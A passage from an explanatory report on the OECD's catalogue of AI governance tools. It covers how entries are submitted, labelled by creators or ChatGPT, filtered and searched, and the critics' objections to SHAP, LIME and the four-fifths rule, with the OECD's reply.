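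According to the study's abstract, "most tools and certifications concentrate on post-development stages", with little guidance for early design or data collection. However, Papademas and colleagues analysed lifecycle stages, target users and required skills only for the 24 trust marks, which are 2.6% of the 938 tools.

Among the trust marks, the most common lifecycle stages were "Verify & validate" and "Operate & monitor", while planning and data collection were much rarer. The marks mainly targeted data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom policy makers. They required skills including programming, data management and general IT.

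As one would expect, trust marks favour the later lifecycle stages. The OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label* entry describes a scheme from a group that included Bosch, Siemens and SAP. It rates an AI product from A to G on each of five qualities, including fairness and privacy, much like the energy label on a fridge. This kind of rating requires a product to assess. Papademas and colleagues would like certification to cover the design process as well, and they may be right that problems are cheaper to fix at that point. But the catalogue can offer design guidance without putting it in a trust mark. For example, New Zealand's toolkit is for government agencies at the planning stage, and the trust marks neglect both those users and that stage.

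### A survey with a different result

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reached seemingly the opposite conclusion about the lifecycle. They searched the academic databases Google Scholar and Scopus and found 1,313 papers. After removing irrelevant papers and those without concrete methods, they had 226 tools, which they labelled by the lifecycle stages and roles each addressed. Two of them first labelled a small subset independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles, where 1 is perfect agreement.

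Only 82 of the 226 tools came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. The percentages below are shares of those 82, and a tool can cover several lifecycle stages.

| Part of the lifecycle | Validated tools in the survey | Trust marks in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 17.1% (deciding whether AI is worthwhile); 32.9% (formulating the problem) | Much less common |
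| Data | 50.0% (collection); 53.7% (processing) | Much less common |
| Modelling | 59.8% | Not among the two most common |
| Testing and validation | 47.6% (testing); 51.2% (validation) | Among the two most common |
| Deployment | 23.2% | Not among the two most common |
| Monitoring | 26.8% | Among the two most common |

The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Both found plenty of support for testing and validation but little for early planning. They differ on data, which is common in the survey but rare among the trust marks, and on monitoring, which is rare in the survey but common among the trust marks.

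Both results can be true because the studies examined different things. A researcher who publishes a fairness method often works on training data or the model itself, whereas a certifier checks a finished product and may return to check whether it still meets the criteria. The labelling rules may also differ. Kuehnert and colleagues recorded the stage that a tool addresses, even if people use it later, so they put model cards under modelling, but an OECD reviewer could reasonably put them under operation.

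The results for users differ for similar reasons. In the survey, 78.0% of the validated tools targeted developers and 53.7% targeted designers, but only 18.3% targeted organisational leaders. Business leaders were among the main users of the trust marks, presumably because seeking a certificate is a business decision. The fewest tools in the survey targeted end users (11.0%) and affected communities (9.8%). Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools meant for governments, so their survey is not evidence that policy makers are neglected.

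Neither study shows how the catalogue's other tools are spread over the lifecycle, and recent listings give only limited evidence. Eight of the 40 entries that the OECD listed first in August and November 2026 had visible lifecycle labels. Seven of those eight had "Verify & validate", and none had a label for data or model building. All eight were technical tools, mostly for testing generative AI. Companies that buy a generative AI model from a supplier usually have no access to its training data, so tools for the later stages may be the only ones they can use.

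## How entries are added, labelled and searched

Tools in the catalogue are sometimes labelled by their makers and sometimes by ChatGPT, and who labels a tool heavily affects whether a search for suitable tools finds it.

### The submission form

Anyone can submit a tool, including people who had no part in making it. On the OECD's online form, submitters describe the tool in up to 80 words and can add its background and objectives. They must include at least one link to a website, a code repository (on GitHub, GitLab or Hugging Face) or a Slack workspace. The Slack option is odd because many workspaces are private, so an outsider could learn nothing about the tool from the link.

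Submitters then add labels in seven groups: type, usage rights and objectives, origin, scope, adoptability, implementation incentives, and keywords. Most groups correspond to dimensions of the 2021 framework, but keywords do not. They presumably let submitters add search terms missing from the fixed lists. Submitters also give an email address and state their relation to the tool. The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, then reviews the submission.

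Creators know their tools best, but they have a reason to label them generously, because each extra objective they list helps more people find the tool.

### Entries from partners and from GitHub

Some entries come from partner organisations. According to Khullar, the AI Standards Hub contributes only the published standards in its database that focus on AI, and adds new ones as they appear. It leaves out drafts and standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity and software engineering, so a company that wants those has to search the hub's own website.

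The OECD also collects tools automatically. According to the OECD's FAQ, a program retrieves AI-related projects from GitHub, classifies them and submits them as technical tools. ChatGPT assigns labels such as the AI principles, purpose, lifecycle stage and target users, and a review follows. The FAQ doesn't explain who carries out this review or how often it changes a label.

Only popular projects qualify, but the FAQ gives two different thresholds. In one paragraph, the cut-off is the 99th percentile for stars (bookmarks) and forks (copies that other programmers make to work on). In another, it is the 90th percentile for each AI principle. Out of 10,000 projects, the first rule would admit about 100 and the second about 1,000. The OECD may have relaxed the rule and left the old text in place.

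The entries don't show which rule applies. One OECD entry, for a small library of fairness programs, lists 98 stars and 45 forks. The library seems too obscure to meet the stricter rule, but it might still qualify because most GitHub projects have hardly any stars. Someone may also have submitted it by hand.

A popular GitHub project is not always software, either. The OECD's *Resources on fairness* entry, with 199 stars, is a reading list that its compilers call "probably biased and incomplete". If the list was added automatically, the OECD's procedure would have labelled it a technical tool, although a reading list is closer to educational material.

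### New metrics after Papers with Code

Anyone can submit a metric too. The OECD says it also finds new metrics automatically through Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code. The process it describes retrieves AI papers, identifies their metrics and use cases, and publishes these in the catalogue. ChatGPT assigns some of the labels, including the principle and the target sector. The FAQ doesn't mention a later review of these labels.

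Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down on about 24 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a would-be successor. Nobody now maintains the public interface that let other programs fetch its data. The data are still publicly available, as Coursera notes, so the OECD could keep using the archive, but it would miss metrics from newer papers.

In June 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that he was reviving the site in a post titled *Reviving Papers with Code*, under the username nielz_r. He said that AI agents read the papers and compile the rankings, and that he checks the results. He had covered only high-impact papers so far. The OECD's FAQ doesn't name a replacement for the original site.

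### Updates and removal

Twice a year, the OECD encourages organisations to submit new tools and update old ones, with help from its business, trade union and civil society partners. Its policy is to remove any entry that goes two years without an update.

It is hard to tell how strictly the OECD applies this rule. The OECD's entries *IBM AI Fairness 360* and *Aequitas* describe two programs that check models for bias. Both entries were in the catalogue by October 2023 and still there in December 2025, but someone may have updated them in between. If a small edit is enough to keep an entry listed, the rule could leave an abandoned program in place while removing a finished checklist that needed no changes.

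### Filters, cards and labels

The tool list has three groups of filters: type, origin and scope. Results appear roughly newest first, 20 to a page. Each card shows a short description and an upload date, and usually the tool's type and country. Some also show objectives and lifecycle stages.

The cards are labelled inconsistently. In August 2026, the OECD listed one risk management framework under the United States, the United Kingdom, China, the EU and "International". Another card, for a toolkit that helps developers decide whether an AI system is ready for release, had no type. On the OECD's November page, four of the 20 cards had no country, so filtering by origin would presumably hide them.

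A user who has found one good tool can also find similar ones, because each label on its entry page links to other tools with that label.

Metrics have a separate list, which can be filtered only by scope. In November 2025 it included both general statistical measures, such as the log odds ratio, and measures for a single task, such as scoring automatic summaries of documents with images. The metrics' cards have a description and sometimes objectives, but no type or country.

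When a search of the metrics finds nothing, the OECD advises users to "remove some filters". This implies that a result must match every filter applied, and the tool list probably works the same way. No OECD source explains whether choosing two values within one filter, such as "Technical" and "Educational", brings up tools with either label or only tools with both. Among the 20 newest tools in November, 13 had at least one of these labels and one had both. Users can find out which rule applies by adding a second value and checking whether the list grows or shrinks.

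### Searching for a fairness tool

Suppose a bank's data scientist wants an open-source program to check a lending model for bias before launch. The obvious search combines four labels: technical, fairness, open source and "Verify & validate". Five tools on the November page have something to do with fairness testing:

| Tool | Role of fairness | Open source, by its description | Lifecycle stages on the card |
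|---|---|---|---|
| TrustEval | One of five qualities tested | Yes | Verify & validate; Deploy; Operate & monitor |
| TrustLLM | One of six qualities tested | Yes | Verify & validate; Operate & monitor |
| EduFair-Bench | Main purpose | Not stated | None |
| FAIRLENS | Main purpose, with validity of responses | Not stated | None |
| AI Bias Auditing Tool | Main purpose | Not stated | None |

An entry may have a lifecycle stage that its card doesn't show. But if the last three entries do lack the label, the search will return at most TrustEval and TrustLLM. Both test generative AI models, so they are a poor choice for a lending model. The AI Bias Auditing Tool, which works on a spreadsheet of decisions, suits the bank best, but the search would leave it out. The open-source filter may also exclude it, because a tool with no usage rights label would fail that filter even if its creator allowed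 free reuse.

A wrong label does the same damage as a missing one. If ChatGPT read that a program changes how a model learns and put it under model building alone, the data scientist wouldn't find it under validation, even if it also had a good set of tests. The risk grows with each filter. If each of the four labels had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a suitable tool would pass all four filters only about 66% of the time:

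0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The 90% is an assumption, because the OECD doesn't publish an error rate. It is still safer to filter by type and objective alone and then read the descriptions, because the lifecycle stage can be interpreted in more than one way. Searching by name can also mislead. FAIRLENS in the table is a Canadian benchmark for models that handle images and text, while FairLens is the Python program for finding bias in data.

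### Learning from other users

A linked use case, such as the one in the OECD's *SHAP* entry, can help users judge a tool. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates how much each input, such as an applicant's income, contributed to a model's output. The entry describes it in one line as a way to explain the output of any machine learning model. It also shows 18,389 GitHub stars and links to a report by the chipmaker Nvidia.

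That report, Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, is on the British government's website in full. Lenders had found SHAP too slow and expensive to use on a large scale. Nvidia and its partners ran it on graphics chips, which cut the time to explain a whole portfolio of loans from days to minutes.

Nvidia sells those chips, so the report is partly an advertisement, but readers learn more about SHAP's weaknesses from it than from the catalogue entry. The results can be very sensitive to the input data unless developers train the model with considerable care. The program can also only approximate the values the underlying theory defines, and some critics think this makes its results less useful. Nvidia adds that the explanations show what the model relied on, not what causes the outcome, so a bank can't infer from them that a higher income would make an applicant repay.

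Other well-known tools, such as AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, had no use cases in December 2025, so visitors had only the descriptions to judge them by.

### What the OECD's review covers

The OECD says that it vets submissions, but in its website's footer it describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". These statements could both be true if staff review the entry and not the tool. They could check that a link works and that a description is neutral without running the software. But the OECD also says in its disclosures that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of information from third parties. Contributors are responsible for checking their own facts. It therefore seems safest to treat the review as a check on whether an entry is plausible and belongs in the catalogue.

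Such a check can still be useful. Several descriptions from late 2026 include frank warnings. According to its entry, xsoft comply, a Korean program that keeps records of what an AI system does, is an early-stage product and doesn't certify legal compliance. The entry for a checklist based on a list of risks from OWASP, a security organisation, includes a warning that OWASP has not endorsed the checklist. Either the submitters or the OECD's staff may have written these warnings. They help prevent misunderstandings, but a buyer still can't tell from them whether the product works.

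### Three disputed methods

In December 2023, Kaye and Dixon listed 15 catalogue entries that use or cite methods they consider unsuitable for judging many AI systems. Twelve involve SHAP, a similar method called LIME, or related techniques. The other three involve the US four-fifths rule. (Kaye and Dixon's lower figure of "at least 12" matches the first group.)

The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines on hiring published in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that accepts 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants has a ratio of 75%, which is below the threshold. Kaye and Dixon object that programmers have built this threshold into software for use outside hiring and outside the United States. Even within US hiring, the rule is only a starting point. In June 2023,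 the head of the federal agency for equal employment called it "a check" and warned that smaller differences may also be unlawful.

SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among the players in a cooperative game. It treats a model's inputs as the players and gives each one a positive or negative number. In one model that predicts house prices, for example, local median income contributes +0.92 to a prediction and median house age contributes −0.22. Kaye and Dixon argue that the method oversimplifies complex models and can mislead. The results also depend on which inputs the analyst counts as players.

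LIME, which dates from 2016, also explains one decision at a time. It randomly samples cases similar to the one in question, then uses a simpler model to approximate how the complex model treats them. Because the sampling is random, a second run on the same decision can produce a different explanation. A bank could therefore give a rejected applicant an explanation that looks precise but that it couldn't reproduce. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate LIME's results.

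These objections do not apply equally to all 15 entries. AI Fairness 360 has more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, and Kaye and Dixon criticise only one of the algorithms. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley estimate the value of training data, so evidence that SHAP explains individual decisions badly has little bearing on how well they work. Kaye and Dixon also acknowledge that experts disagree about how well the disputed methods work. The findings are a strong reason to add warnings to the entries, but a weaker reason to remove them.

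Kaye and Dixon also question popularity as a test for admission. They cite a survey of data scientists who used SHAP-based tools. Many couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. An automated process that selects projects by their GitHub stars could make this worse if visitors see a listing in an OECD catalogue as a further sign of quality.

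### The OECD's reply

Andrews reported in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Karine Perset, replying for the OECD, agreed with the concerns. Perset said that the OECD couldn't vet every tool and didn't recommend any of them. It was working on a way for people to report possible problems, and it accepted feedback on particular tools, including ideas for testing methods such as SHAP and LIME. Andrews also noted that Dixon, one of the critics, had helped to create the catalogue.

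In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye argued that tools need better evaluation before publication, especially by organisations as influential as the OECD. She and Dixon had proposed extra fields for catalogue entries, including the context a tool suits, evidence that it is valid and reliable, user reviews, and who paid for it. The current submission form has no group with any of these names. Its question about the submitter's relation to the tool comes closest to covering funding, but the answer wouldn't necessarily reveal who paid for the tool.

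At least six of the 15 entries were still in the catalogue in late 2025. SHAP, LIME, ShapleyVIC and Beta Shapley were on the OECD's metrics list in November, and AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas were among the tools in December. The descriptions of those two tools contained no warning about the four-fifths rule. Many entry pages have a "Modify this tool" link, which people could perhaps use to report a problem, but it isn't clear that this is the reporting system Perset described.

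The OECD could add a warning without a new system, by including a sentence in the AI Fairness 360 description explaining that one of the algorithms draws on a threshold from US hiring guidelines. The description would still be within the 80-word limit.
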